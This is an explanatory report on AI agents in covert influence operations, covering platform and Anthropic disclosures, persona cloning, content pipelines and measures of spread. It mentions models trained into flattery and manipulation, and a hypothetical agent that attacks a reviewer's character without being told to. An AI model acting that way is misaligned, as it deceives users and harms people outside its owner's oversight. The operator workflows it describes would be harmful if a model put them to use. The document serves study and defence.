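# Manipulation, misinformation and social destabilisation by AI agents

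## What does it mean to misuse an AI agent in a social environment?

An AI agent is a computer system, built on a language model of the kind behind ChatGPT, that plans, uses software tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little human help. Most agents do ordinary work such as writing code, booking travel and answering customers. But an agent that can hold a social media account and remember the people it talks to can also pose as a citizen, befriend a stranger, pass on a false story or make a fringe opinion look popular. Governments and criminals did all of these things by hand long before language models existed, and the first change agents bring is that they take less human labour.

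The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment published in February 2026, documented real attempts to influence people with AI. Whether such attempts change outcomes is much less settled. The report found limited systematic evidence that this manipulation was widespread, or that it was effective compared with content made by humans.

### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot replies and then waits for its user, so a false rumour it writes doesn't spread until a person posts it. Developers turn the model behind a chatbot into an agent by adding scaffolding, which is code that connects the model to memory, a web browser and other tools, and runs it through repeated rounds of planning, acting and checking the result.

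*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents and included a product only if it had four properties. It had to work with little supervision (autonomy), break a broad aim such as "make money" into smaller steps (goal complexity), change things in the world as well as converse (interaction with its environment), and handle vague instructions across different tasks (generality). The bar was modest in practice, since three tool calls without help were enough to meet part of it.

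Some of the business agents in the index are triggered by events, such as an incoming email, and run without human involvement. For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documentation that the system discloses by default that it is an AI. This doesn't prove concealment, but people who meet these agents online can't count on being told. Staufer and colleagues note that agents can cause harm directly, whereas chatbots often cause it through a human who acts on their output.

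An environment is social when it contains people or other agents who respond to what the agent does. Members of a discussion group, for example, may quote, mock, ignore or repeat what the agent writes. The agent can use those reactions to shape what it writes next. If one version of a message draws replies and another draws none, it can model the next message on the first. This makes harm hard to find by looking at single outputs. A friendly note about someone's grandchildren is harmless in itself, but it may be the fortieth message in a friendship that an operator set up to ask for money.

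### Covert campaigns and false content

*The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) defines influence operations as efforts to influence public or political debate and decision-making that rely at least partly on covert activity. The covert activity is the most important part of the definition because it separates an influence operation, such as a party inventing two hundred pensioners to praise its policy, from open campaigning, such as a party buying an advertisement under its own name.

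*InfoOps Bench* (2026), a safety test for AI models, uses the related term "information operations" and limits it to one state's attempts to influence public opinion in another. This excludes governments that target their own citizens and private firms that work for paying clients, so counts from different sources may not match. A wider definition is more useful here because nothing about the technology restricts its use to states.

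Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is a narrower term from platform enforcement. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, applies it to networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead others about who they are. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), its investigators judge the behaviour and ignore the content, so a network that posts only true statements under invented names still breaks the rule. Meta has widened the concept over time. The change log of its policy page, *Inauthentic Behavior*, shows that an earlier wording covered only operations whose main aim was to manipulate public debate. The current wording drops that condition. Since it began publishing its findings, Meta has traced such networks to 81 countries, most often Russia (53 networks), Iran (41) and China (14), though these counts exclude any networks it missed.

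Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention behind it. It becomes disinformation when the person spreading it knows that it is false. A story that an operator invents and spreads is disinformation, but it is only misinformation when people who believe it pass it on. A language model produces misinformation when it gets a fact wrong, and disinformation when an operator uses it to spread something they know is false.

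An influence operation can spread genuine material through a false source. In 2016 Russian military intelligence stole thousands of emails from the Democratic National Committee, the governing body of the US Democratic Party, and offered them to journalists through an invented activist. The documents were genuine, and Nimmo recounts that several senior party officials lost their jobs because of the leak.

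### Persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion

Some influence is acceptable, and the usual test is how it affects a person's ability to reason. The distinctions that follow come from *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study. Suppose an agent is trying to get a retired woman to move her savings into a particular fund.

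In rational persuasion, an agent recommending a fund to an investor states the fund's fees and past returns, discloses who pays for the advice, and gives her time to check this information. It is open about its aim, and it succeeds only if its reasons hold up when she examines them.

Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's scrutiny. For example, an agent has learned from earlier chats that a woman dreads becoming a burden to her children. It steers every conversation back to that dread until she signs a document, though each sentence it tells her may be true.

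Deception is a special case of manipulation in which the agent deliberately causes a false belief, for instance by telling someone that the state guarantees a fund when it doesn't. Coercion forcibly narrows a person's options, for instance when the agent threatens to send their private messages to their family unless they transfer money. The person may give in even if they reason perfectly well.

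The line between persuasion and manipulation is blurry in practice. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists tactics such as the guilt trip, peer pressure and gaslighting (making someone doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on yours). A doctor who frightens a smoker with accurate figures also uses emotion, but few people would call that manipulation. The difference seems to be whether the emotion helps the person see her situation or stops her from looking at it, and no automatic test can reliably determine which.

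Akbulut and colleagues measure propensity and efficacy separately. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics. It is a proxy for harm in the process, since trying to bypass someone's reasoning wrongs them even if the attempt fails. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or actions change after talking to the model, and it is a proxy for harm in the outcome. A model could flatter and frighten people in every message without changing what they believe or do. Efficacy also includes changes of mind caused by honest arguments, so a high score alone does not show that a model was manipulative.

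### Three levels of harm

The retired woman's case concerns one person's judgement. She believes or does something that she would have rejected if she had looked fairly at the reasons. Experimenters can study this individual level directly by questioning people before and after a conversation.

A social norm is a shared expectation about how to behave, and a convention is a norm that people follow mainly because others do. People learn both by watching each other, so a crowd of invented members can harm a community by misleading it about what is normal. They can do this without arguing for anything, by behaving as though the matter were settled. The result is a synthetic consensus, a false appearance that many independent people agree.

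The remaining level is the institutions through which people in a society settle disputes: courts, electoral commissions, statistical offices and news media. Social destabilisation means lasting damage to the trust, order or procedures that settling disputes requires.

Harm to individuals doesn't establish harm to society, or vice versa. Akbulut and colleagues raise the possibility that slight harms to individuals add up to a large one for society, but they may also cancel out, or fade before anyone votes. A campaign that changes no opinions might still damage confidence in elections once newspapers expose it. An experiment in which participants shift a few points on a scale is evidence about those participants, but showing harm to a parliament or a court requires further evidence.

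### Misuse, side effects and harm that nobody ordered

Misuse in the strict sense occurs when a person or group, such as a state agency, a consultancy or a fraud ring, gives agents a harmful aim and the agents pursue it. Most of the cases that platforms and AI companies publish are of this kind, because their investigators look for the people or groups directing the agents.

Training can produce similar behaviour even when nobody intends it. After a model's initial training, developers shape its behaviour through post-training, often by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Raters may prefer flattery to correction, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this method may reward models for manipulating users. It also cites studies in which models became more persuasive when they were trained on whether they had convinced the user. If a company tunes a sales agent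 on completed purchases and misleading customers increases sales, the tuning will favour misleading them, even if the company does not want that.

An agent can also cause harm that nobody told it to cause. Suppose an agent's owner asks it to get a piece of work accepted, a reviewer rejects the work, and the agent publishes an attack on the reviewer's character. The owner didn't ask for the attack and may not hear of it for days.

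The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a related division into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which are broad harms from widespread deployment. Flattery learned in training and an unprompted personal attack might both count as malfunctions under this division, but they are worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. Flattery calls for a change in what developers reward, and unprompted attacks call for limits on what an agent may do without asking. Neither remedy does much to stop an operator who is determined to misuse an agent.

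### The malicious swarm

The most discussed picture of deliberate misuse comes from Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, an article in *Science* by 22 researchers. They define a malicious AI swarm by five properties:

- Its agents keep lasting identities and memories, so that a persona can refer in June to what a neighbour told it in March.
- The agents coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content.
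- They adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to what people answer.
- They need very little human oversight.
- They can operate across several platforms.

Older coordinated campaigns relied on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts, and investigators caught many of them because the accounts behaved too much alike. A swarm's accounts would show fewer of these similarities. The definition excludes campaigns in which employees approve every post or accounts keep no memory of earlier conversations, though such campaigns may still be automated and harmful.

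The article is a forecast with some documented elements, and it distinguishes between the two. Deepfakes (realistic fabricated audio or video) appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and language models had shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory studies. The single adversary who runs thousands of adaptive personas is a projection. Schroeder and colleagues call their accounts of how such swarms could harm democracy "conditional claims", which depend on how platforms rank posts, sell advertising and moderate content.

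### What people achieved without AI

Any claim that agents make influence operations more powerful needs a baseline. The best-studied one is the Twitter campaign of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation in St Petersburg with close links to the state, whose employees posed as Americans before the 2016 presidential election. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the campaign and linked their answers to the posts in their timelines.

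The researchers estimated from their sample that 32 million Americans had at least one of the agency's posts in their feeds over eight months, but 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposures and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month before the vote, the average user's timeline had about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median user's timeline had none. The posts also went largely to people who needed no convincing, with strong Republicans receiving roughly nine times as many as Democrats or independents.

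The researchers then compared each person's views early in the campaign with their views just before the election. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, perceived polarisation or voting, including shifts to a third party or to not voting. For 17 of the 18 measures of attitudes and polarisation, they could rule out a relationship larger than a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small. Their central estimate was a vote shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him.

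This is strong evidence about a narrow question. The study was observational, covered only Twitter posts, and couldn't test the effects of the hacked emails or of the long public argument about Russian interference that followed. Eady and colleagues say that the campaign may have worked through the domestic reaction to it.

Schroeder and colleagues read the episode as showing that human staff make a campaign expensive, slow and hard to refine by trial and error, and that AI could lift these limits. That may be right, but the exposure figures suggest another bottleneck. The agency had plenty of posts, but they mostly reached a small group of people who already agreed. Cheaper writing would not have fixed that, so agents would have to do better at reaching the undecided or at winning the trust of those they reached.

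### The Breakout Scale

Few operations receive a study like that one, and investigators who find a live campaign can't wait years for survey data. Nimmo proposed the Breakout Scale for these investigators. It ranks an operation by how far its material has spread from where the operators planted it.

| Category | What has happened | An example from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| One | The material stays in one community on one platform | A burst of 15,000 tweets against Polish protesters in 2017, which died within a couple of hours |
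| Two | It spreads on one platform, or sits on several without spreading | Spamouflage Dragon, a pro-Chinese network whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
| Three | It spreads to many communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the press reported it |
| Four | Mainstream media pick it up | An Iranian operation's false story about Qatar and the World Cup, which Reuters briefly reported |
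| Five | Celebrities or leading politicians repeat it | The actor Woody Harrelson sharing a false claim about 5G networks and COVID-19 |
| Six | It brings about a policy response or other concrete action, or carries a call for violence | The stolen Democratic Party emails and the resignations that followed |

A category describes an operation at one moment, and it can fall as well as rise. According to Nimmo, the Internet Research Agency reached Category Six in 2016 but had fallen back to a single platform with limited spread by October 2019.

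The scale measures how far an operation spreads, not whether it changes minds. In May 2016 the agency organised two opposing rallies outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and the invitation to one of them encouraged people to bring firearms. That put the operation in Category Six, the top of the scale. Fewer than a dozen protesters came, about 60 people turned out against them, and nobody was hurt. For the same year, Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between the agency's tweets and how people voted. The two results are compatible, because an investigator who sees armed strangers about to meet has to treat the case as urgent, whatever a survey may later show.

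AI agents expose a different weakness in the scale. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the scale suits campaigns that seek to go viral but works poorly for those that don't need wide exposure. It quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which shut down an operation that used fake personas on behalf of clients and concluded in April 2025 that investigators also need ways to assess relationship building and integration into communities. An agent that spent a year becoming a trusted member of one online forum, and then used that trust, might never leave Category One, the same category as the Polish tweets that vanished in an afternoon.

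## How do operators use AI agents to run influence campaigns?

The operators of a covert influence campaign have to find an audience, invent people for that audience to trust, produce material for those people to post, get it seen and judge whether the campaign is working. They can now use an AI model for part of the work at every stage. In the documented cases, operators still made the political decisions themselves, such as whom to attack, whom to praise and which story to invent.

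The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes nine influence operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026.

### The nine operations

Social media platforms usually discover an influence operation when its posts are already circulating. Anthropic may discover one earlier, because operators use Claude to plan their campaigns and draft their material. However, several of the nine operations it caught were already publishing, and one had put out almost nine thousand articles.

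| Operation | Who ran it, according to Anthropic | Main use of Claude | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in the Central African Republic | A media coordinator for a Russian state influence body | Scripts, staff contracts and staff assessments | Four |
| Iranian institutions | People working in or for three state propaganda bodies | Manuals, personas, campaign plans and posts | Three |
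| Fake news in Bangladesh | One person in a rural district | Invented stories in fixed batches | Three |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | One operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Testimony, dossiers and social media content | Three |
| Fake local news sites | A French advertising agency | Articles in about 20 languages | Two |
| Malaysian election platform | People linked to an Istanbul technology company, which denies involvement | Software for profiling voters and running fake accounts | Two |
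| Iranian opposition network | People linked to the exiled group MEK | Impersonation, profiling and posts | Two |
| Kenyan political posts | One unidentified operator with a marketing business | Batches of 50 posts | One |
| Russian state media | Four people supplying state outlets | Rewriting, translation and broadcast captions | No rating |

Anthropic assigned the Breakout categories itself, and some look too high. It put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, but it found no evidence of an audience beyond those accounts. Nimmo meant Category Three for material that spreads to many communities, so Category Two seems a better fit.

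Anthropic chose these cases as its most notable and novel, so they aren't evidence of how common such misuse is or what it usually looks like. They also leave out operators who run an open-weight model on their own machines or use only a competitor's product. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes comparable cases that OpenAI found, including fake journalists and a propaganda "think-tank". Once material leaves Claude, Anthropic can track it only through public sources and what other companies share.

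A company that reports on its own product also has a conflict of interest, because it has reasons to look vigilant, and outsiders can't read the conversations on which its findings rest. In a report carried by the American radio station WDBO, Cornell University computer scientist John Thickstun raises the broader concern that AI companies are making value judgements for whole societies without democratic oversight.

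### Choosing targets

The operators of the Malaysian platform loaded census figures, election data and millions of voter records into software they had built with Claude. They used it to profile voters in each of the country's 222 parliamentary constituencies, and targeted race, religion and royalty, which Anthropic calls Malaysia's most sensitive faultlines.

Political parties in many countries openly profile voters, and a campaign team with a database and a few analysts could do this without AI. Claude mostly contributed engineering. It wrote software that linked the voter data to the rest of the campaign, while the operators chose the country, the divisions to exploit and the people to smear.

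The rest of the campaign consisted of about a thousand fake accounts on X, a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse and invented intelligence dossiers. To fill the site, the operators collected genuine Malaysian reporting, had the model rewrite it several times and published the result under made-up bylines. They also ran articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets as if they were independent Malaysian journalism. The dossiers made accusations against an opposition politician and several civil-society organisations, but Claude's own searches found no support for these claims. Claude refused some requests and identified one dossier as material for political defamation, but the operators continued the project.

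Detailed data about voters doesn't mean that the operation moved any of them. Anthropic found no evidence that real communities took up the material.

Other operators targeted specific people. The UAE-linked operator researched 18 members of the European Parliament and prominent journalists. The operator also compiled dossiers on United Nations experts who, according to Al-Monitor's *Anthropic says UAE-linked AI op targeted UN experts over Sudan* (2026), had criticised the UAE's alleged role in Sudan's war. The Iranian opposition network collected material from more than 500 social media channels and built profiles of people inside Iran, which it grouped by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. Reading that many channels by hand would take a team a long time. With a model doing the reading, even a small group can prepare a separate approach for each person.

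### Building personas

Most fake accounts have only a name, an AI-generated photograph and a few opinions. They work as a group, so no single account has to be convincing. The Iranian opposition network also impersonated a man its targets already knew.

Anthropic links this network to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK) and its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran. At least four of the people involved worked for the council's official media. The network shared an AI agent called Viktor, which ran on Claude. One operator had the agent clone an activist's personal Telegram account, told it in Persian that it was now that man, and had it read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style. The agent then held live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, these contacts did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

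The network also used these conversations to gather information. It analysed almost 52,000 archived messages and drew up psychological dossiers on dozens of people in Iran. At one point it sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. The risk of talking politics with a friend in Iran depends on who the friend is, and these people had no way to judge that risk.

A language model retains nothing between sessions unless software stores it and feeds it back. The operators therefore gave each workspace long-term memory files, with lists of banned words, approved sources and rules for managing accounts. One operator added the MEK's founding doctrine as "strategic base data" for the others to reuse. These files allowed the agent to keep producing material without a person directing every session, and allowed operators who had no visible contact with each other to keep their messaging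 consistent.

People still supervised the work and decided on the message. A committee approved material, and staff corrected it and passed it on to managers. The operators referred repeatedly to the MEK's leadership and to a contract, so the campaign was probably directed centrally, though Anthropic couldn't verify this. Their Persian posts changed the 2022 protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" to the MEK's own version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". AI-generated figures made to look like average Iranians promoted the ten-point plan of the council's president, Maryam Rajavi. The network's Instagram accounts left the group's name out of their first posts to look neutral.

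This operation comes closest of the nine to the malicious swarm that Schroeder and colleagues predicted, because its agent had a lasting memory and replied to real people. It does not meet their definition because so many humans took part.

The commercial service that Anthropic exposed in 2025, which had at least four sub-operations, also used more than 100 lasting personas. According to Software Plaza's *Claude AI exploited in global influence campaign using 100+ fake political personas*, the operators kept a structured file on what each persona had done and how its political views were developing, so that it could change its position over time and remain believable. Unlike the cloned activist, whose contacts already trusted him, these personas had to earn people's trust.

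### Producing content

One person in Gaibandha District, in northern Bangladesh, used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. A program named fake_news_3.py repeatedly asked Claude for 15 headlines, 3 detailed stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image descriptions, the output of about a hundred such requests. The operator converted the text into audio and video, and a second script scheduled the videos for YouTube a month or more ahead. The operator also planned to feed livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok.

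The stories favoured the Awami League, which has been out of power since the 2024 uprising, and accused its opponents of being foreign agents or wanting Taliban-style rule. The intended viewers were rural party supporters who read little, and the operator asked for stories simple enough for villagers to follow. "No one knows the news is fake," the operator wrote. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for the work.

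The program was automated but hardly an agent in the full sense, because it did not plan or learn from viewers. The operator chose the audience, enemies and tone at the start, and each further story then took very little effort.

Russian state media already had newsrooms, so people there used Claude for sub-editing. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used it to turn Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles, and spread defamatory claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025. An employee of a state-owned outlet used it to write tickers, captions and voice-over scripts, some of which went on air. The users chose the stories and decided how certain they should sound. In one of these cases, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the caveats and present everything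 as confirmed.

The Kenyan operator asked Claude for even less. The operator supplied the topic, talking points and hashtags, and Claude turned them into batches of 50 posts that read like spontaneous remarks by ordinary Kenyans. Many posts praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart ahead of the 2027 election.

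### Distributing it

AI has made writing easier more than any other stage of an influence campaign, but the French case suggests that writing achieves little by itself. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The operators registered the domains within ten weeks in mid-2025. Each site posed as a local newsroom with invented reporters, and together the sites published at least 8,913 articles. Every site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the posts.

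Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch and based others on the work of real journalists. The operators' software set each article's format, length and links to other articles, so that the operators could publish automatically and rank higher in search engines. The operators often slanted one source story in opposite directions for different audiences. They also added politics to stories that had none, or reused a story in an unrelated part of the world without its original context.

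On 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic believes it stopped the network early, but its report covers only operations it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the sites must have been running for more than two months before Anthropic stopped them. Most of the articles drew little visible engagement, and Anthropic saw no spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts.

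Some operators also target institutions, where they don't need many readers. The UAE-linked operator ran about 300 fake influencer accounts. Its plan also included a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one and published human-rights reports written for the state. The operator also prepared testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council as though they were independent witnesses to the war in Sudan, and made sure that neither speech mentioned the UAE.

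Anthropic contradicts itself about whether the testimony was delivered. It refers in its list of trends to testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but says in its account of the case that it can't confirm the testimony reached its intended audience. The second version is safer to rely on. If the speeches were given, they may have mattered more than thousands of unread articles, because the council hears witnesses to learn what happened.

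Operators with a broadcaster have largely solved distribution. In Bangui, Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to produce material for the radio station Lengo Songo. The Russian mercenary company Wagner created and funded the station, according to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. The station broadcast the material daily on FM, and local news outlets also carried it. This operation has the highest rating of the nine because of that reach. The Iranian institutions also had their own channels. Dozens of activists repackaged material from the security services, and paid campaigns distributed it through more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms.

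### Measuring the response and revising

The documented campaigns were weakest at measuring whether they worked. The Malaysian platform had dashboards that counted likes and views for each person it promoted or attacked, and a setting for how many artificial views each should receive. One request was for a million views on the prime minister's account, though this doesn't show that he or his office knew about it. The dashboard for one senior official recorded figures in the millions. Anthropic couldn't verify these numbers because they came from the operators' own software. Even if accurate, they would be a poor guide to persuasion, because a network that counts views it generated itself is mostly measuring its own activity.

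The operator used Claude to help score articles from a radio station in Bangui against political criteria, recommend which employees to keep or dismiss, and draft contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Claude refused the operator's most dangerous request, which was to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them.

Operators revised their methods. Members of the MEK-linked network added instructions to the agent's memory files as they went along, and the agent responded to what the activist's contacts wrote. But Anthropic describes no campaign that tested several versions of a message on the public and automatically used the results to rewrite the next one.

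Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe a more complete system. Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues (2025) discussed them on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare. According to Lawfare's summary of the episode, the "Smart Propaganda System" collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates resilient personas. The summary also mentions operations aimed at the Hong Kong protests of 2020 and Taiwan's 2024 election.

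Internal documents are good evidence of what a company set out to build, but weaker evidence that the system worked as described, because companies exaggerate in plans and sales material. The documents also can't show that anyone in Hong Kong or Taiwan changed their mind. The Hong Kong protests came two years before the release of ChatGPT, so anything GoLaxy did there is weak evidence about today's agents.

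### Staffing and cost

Anthropic judges that, without AI, the Iranian institutions would have needed a fully staffed office to produce their manuals, persona systems and planning papers. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that individual employees or contractors can increasingly automate state surveillance work that used to take teams. Neither claim comes with a budget or a before-and-after comparison.

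AI agents reduce the labour needed to write articles and build software. A writer who finished ten articles a day would need about three and a half years of working days to produce the French network's 8,913 articles, and would have to know some 20 languages. The Malaysian operators used Claude to build tools that might otherwise have required several programmers.

Most of these operations still relied on staff, however. The MEK-linked network had a committee and managers, the Iranian content factory had dozens of activists, and the station in Bangui hired and dismissed employees. AI seems to have raised each person's output in these organisations. Only the smallest operations, such as the one in Bangladesh, came close to running without staff.

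AI has not lowered every cost. Operators still need accounts that platforms don't remove, and above all they need an audience. The main limit on the French sites was how many people they could reach, as it had been for the Internet Research Agency. But cheap production makes failure less expensive. An agency can launch 70 sites, lose nearly all of them and try again, where a campaign that had to pay staff might have given up.

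Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda at Georgetown University, accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but she treats their influence on public opinion as an open question.

### Influence for hire and deniability

A government or party can pay a private firm to run a covert campaign. The client can then deny knowing about it, and the firm can present itself as a marketing agency or software vendor. The Malaysian platform, for example, was disguised as a tool for countering disinformation. AI lets smaller firms do this work, because an agency that already writes advertisements and manages accounts for shops needs few new skills to do the same for a politician. The Kenyan operator used the same template for political posts and retail brands. An operator in another of Anthropic's cases was preparing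 a course to teach others the workflow.

Hired campaigns are hard to trace back to whoever paid. Anthropic concluded that the French agency changed its politics to suit its customers, but it couldn't identify any of them. Its main clue was 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, less than 4% of the output. They mostly took the government's side and may point to a client with a stake in the conflict with Rwanda. A business that earned money from search traffic might also have published articles across the political spectrum, so the case for paying clients is plausible but incomplete.

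Using AI also creates a new risk of exposure for operators, because instructions they might once have given in a meeting now go to a foreign company that can read them. The Iranian users disguised their locations but then named their institutions and roles in conversation. The UAE-linked operator gave Claude a file that set out the mission for hundreds of sessions and named the senior officials the work was for.

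Evidence of this kind can still be hard to act on. Anthropic reported clear links between the Malaysian platform and BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company, and said the company had sold access to the platform. Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026) reported that the company denied any involvement, knowledge or approval. The company said it was checking whether someone, possibly a former associate, had used its name, and promised to file a criminal complaint against whoever was responsible.

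After allegations that an AI influence operation had targeted Malaysian voters, politicians wanted an official answer before the next general election. *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Barisan Nasional, a member of the governing coalition, and the youth wing of one of its parties called for a joint investigation. The case went to the national communications regulator, the MCMC, from which the platform's operators had sought a contract, apparently without success. *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response* (Morden, 2026) reports that on 23 November, more than ten weeks after the allegations became public, a deputy minister told parliament that the inquiry had made no further progress because the regulator was still waiting for a response from Anthropic.

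## How much do agents do on their own, and whom do they reach?

In the campaigns that Anthropic described, people chose the targets and the message. On 18 September 2026, The New York Times described campaigns in which people seemed to do much less. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents* (2026), the newspaper found that groups in Iran, China and Israel had deployed hundreds of AI agents on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. The agents opened fake accounts by themselves and filled them with false information about politics and current events. The campaigns involved thousands of accounts.

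US officials told the Times that this was among the first influence campaigns in which agents built on Chinese models handled every stage, from creating accounts to coordinating the messaging. The models were open-weight, so the operators could modify them, and no developer could monitor the work or stop it.

The Jerusalem Post's headline called these campaigns "first-of-their-kind", but the officials said only "one of the first", and they were talking about Chinese models. The commercial service that Anthropic exposed in 2025 was already using Claude to run more than 100 lasting personas.

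### Who stands behind the Times account

American intelligence agencies and outside security experts traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in Iran and China and to two private Israeli firms. The central claim, that agents handled every stage, comes from US officials whom The Jerusalem Post does not name. Intelligence agencies may have evidence that nobody else has, such as material from the operators' own computers. But these officials work for a government in conflict with Iran, and outsiders can't check the claim without seeing the evidence. The Times also quoted Kyle Crichton of Georgetown University, who expects agent-led campaigns to become more common because agents can blend in with human users. His judgement is about the technology and doesn't confirm what happened in these cases.

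IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company started by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group, is the best-supported case because it confirmed part of the story. The Times reported that about 1,000 of IntelEye's AI-powered accounts posted for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before an Israeli election. Co-founder Maor Sellek said that the company had bought 10,000 accounts to be run by agents built on the Chinese model DeepSeek, but that only about 1,000 worked. The agents left comments to boost engagement with other posts, without much success.

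Sellek denies that this was an influence campaign and calls it defensive research into how people could misuse poorly safeguarded models. Posting on both sides fits a test, but also an attempt to inflame an argument, so the posts don't show which it was. His account weakens the claim about every stage, at least for IntelEye, because the company bought its accounts, so the agents didn't have to create them. Israelinfo (2026), a Russian-language news site in Israel, summarised the campaigns reported in the Times as first attempts that were still crude.

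### A ladder of autonomy

"Running a campaign from end to end" can mean two different things. An agent might carry out every stage of a plan that a person wrote, or it might also decide what the plan should be. A simple script can cover many stages without deciding anything. The cases are easier to compare if they are sorted by who chooses the next step:

- AI writes: a person asks for a text, picture or video and decides what to do with it.
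- AI runs a fixed pipeline: software calls the model again and again and posts the results, following steps that a person laid down beforehand.
- AI adapts within a plan: people set the aim and the audience, and an agent chooses its next action in the light of what has happened so far.
- AI sets the plan: people supply a broad goal, and an agent chooses the audience, message and tactics and revises them as it goes.

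A system adapts if the responses it gets change what it does next. A fixed pipeline can look adaptive because a language model writes a different reply to every post it reads. The Bangladeshi program that requested 15 headlines at a time was a fixed pipeline. The agent that impersonated an Iranian activist on Telegram adapted within a plan, since it had to keep up conversations with people who replied.

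If the officials are right, the agents in the Iranian and Chinese campaigns reported by the Times adapted within a plan. An agent can handle every stage of a campaign without choosing whom to attack or what political result to seek, and the officials don't claim that these agents made those choices. IntelEye's agents probably had the same level of autonomy, because Sellek says they controlled the accounts, though a fixed pipeline could also have left the kind of comments he describes.

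### What Meta found a month earlier

Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, mainly covers the first half of the year. Every influence network that Meta disclosed in it used generative AI, which Meta considers a real change from a year earlier. The uses ranged from a single profile photo to automated production of text, images and video.

In much of this activity, AI wrote what people told it to write. One Russian network supported a party in Armenia's June 2026 election. It addressed Armenians in Germany through a persona called Ani, supposedly a 25-year-old living between Berlin and Yerevan. The faces in the network's AI-made videos matched those in its AI-made profile photos. Keeping an invented face consistent used to take a lot of manual work, so this helps operators, but the AI isn't deciding anything.

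Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts run by an Israeli influence-for-hire network, which probably served several clients. The main accounts posed as local news sources, religious organisations and activists in countries including France, Britain, Togo and Angola. Clusters of automated accounts used an AI model to write relevant comments under the main accounts' posts, so that the posts would look popular and the platform would show them to more people. The operators called this "Mother-Child". The pipeline was fixed, and only the comments varied from post to post.

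Meta did not name a company. The 1,044 Instagram accounts are close in number to IntelEye's thousand or so working accounts, but that is weak evidence of a link, since Israel isn't among the countries that Meta listed as targets.

Meta concluded that operators were starting to build AI into software that makes, adjusts and posts material "with minimal human intervention per unit of output". The Jerusalem Post quoted this without the last four words, which makes the systems sound more independent than Meta claimed. For example, a programmer who takes a 40-hour week to build a tool that posts 100,000 comments has worked less than two seconds per comment, but still designed every step. Meta also said in the same document that it had not yet seen threat actors use agentic AI "extensively at scale".

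Meta and the Times could both be right. The campaigns the Times described may have come later, or been too small to count as extensive. Meta can also see accounts, posts and the connections between them, but not an open-weight model running on the operator's own machines, so it might struggle to tell an agent from a well-written script.

### Is the Iranian network the same one?

One of the networks in Meta's August report closely resembles the Iranian campaign described in the Times. It had 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts run from Iran. The operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in American cities such as San Diego and Atlanta, and ran political meme accounts, some of them critical of Republicans. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts.

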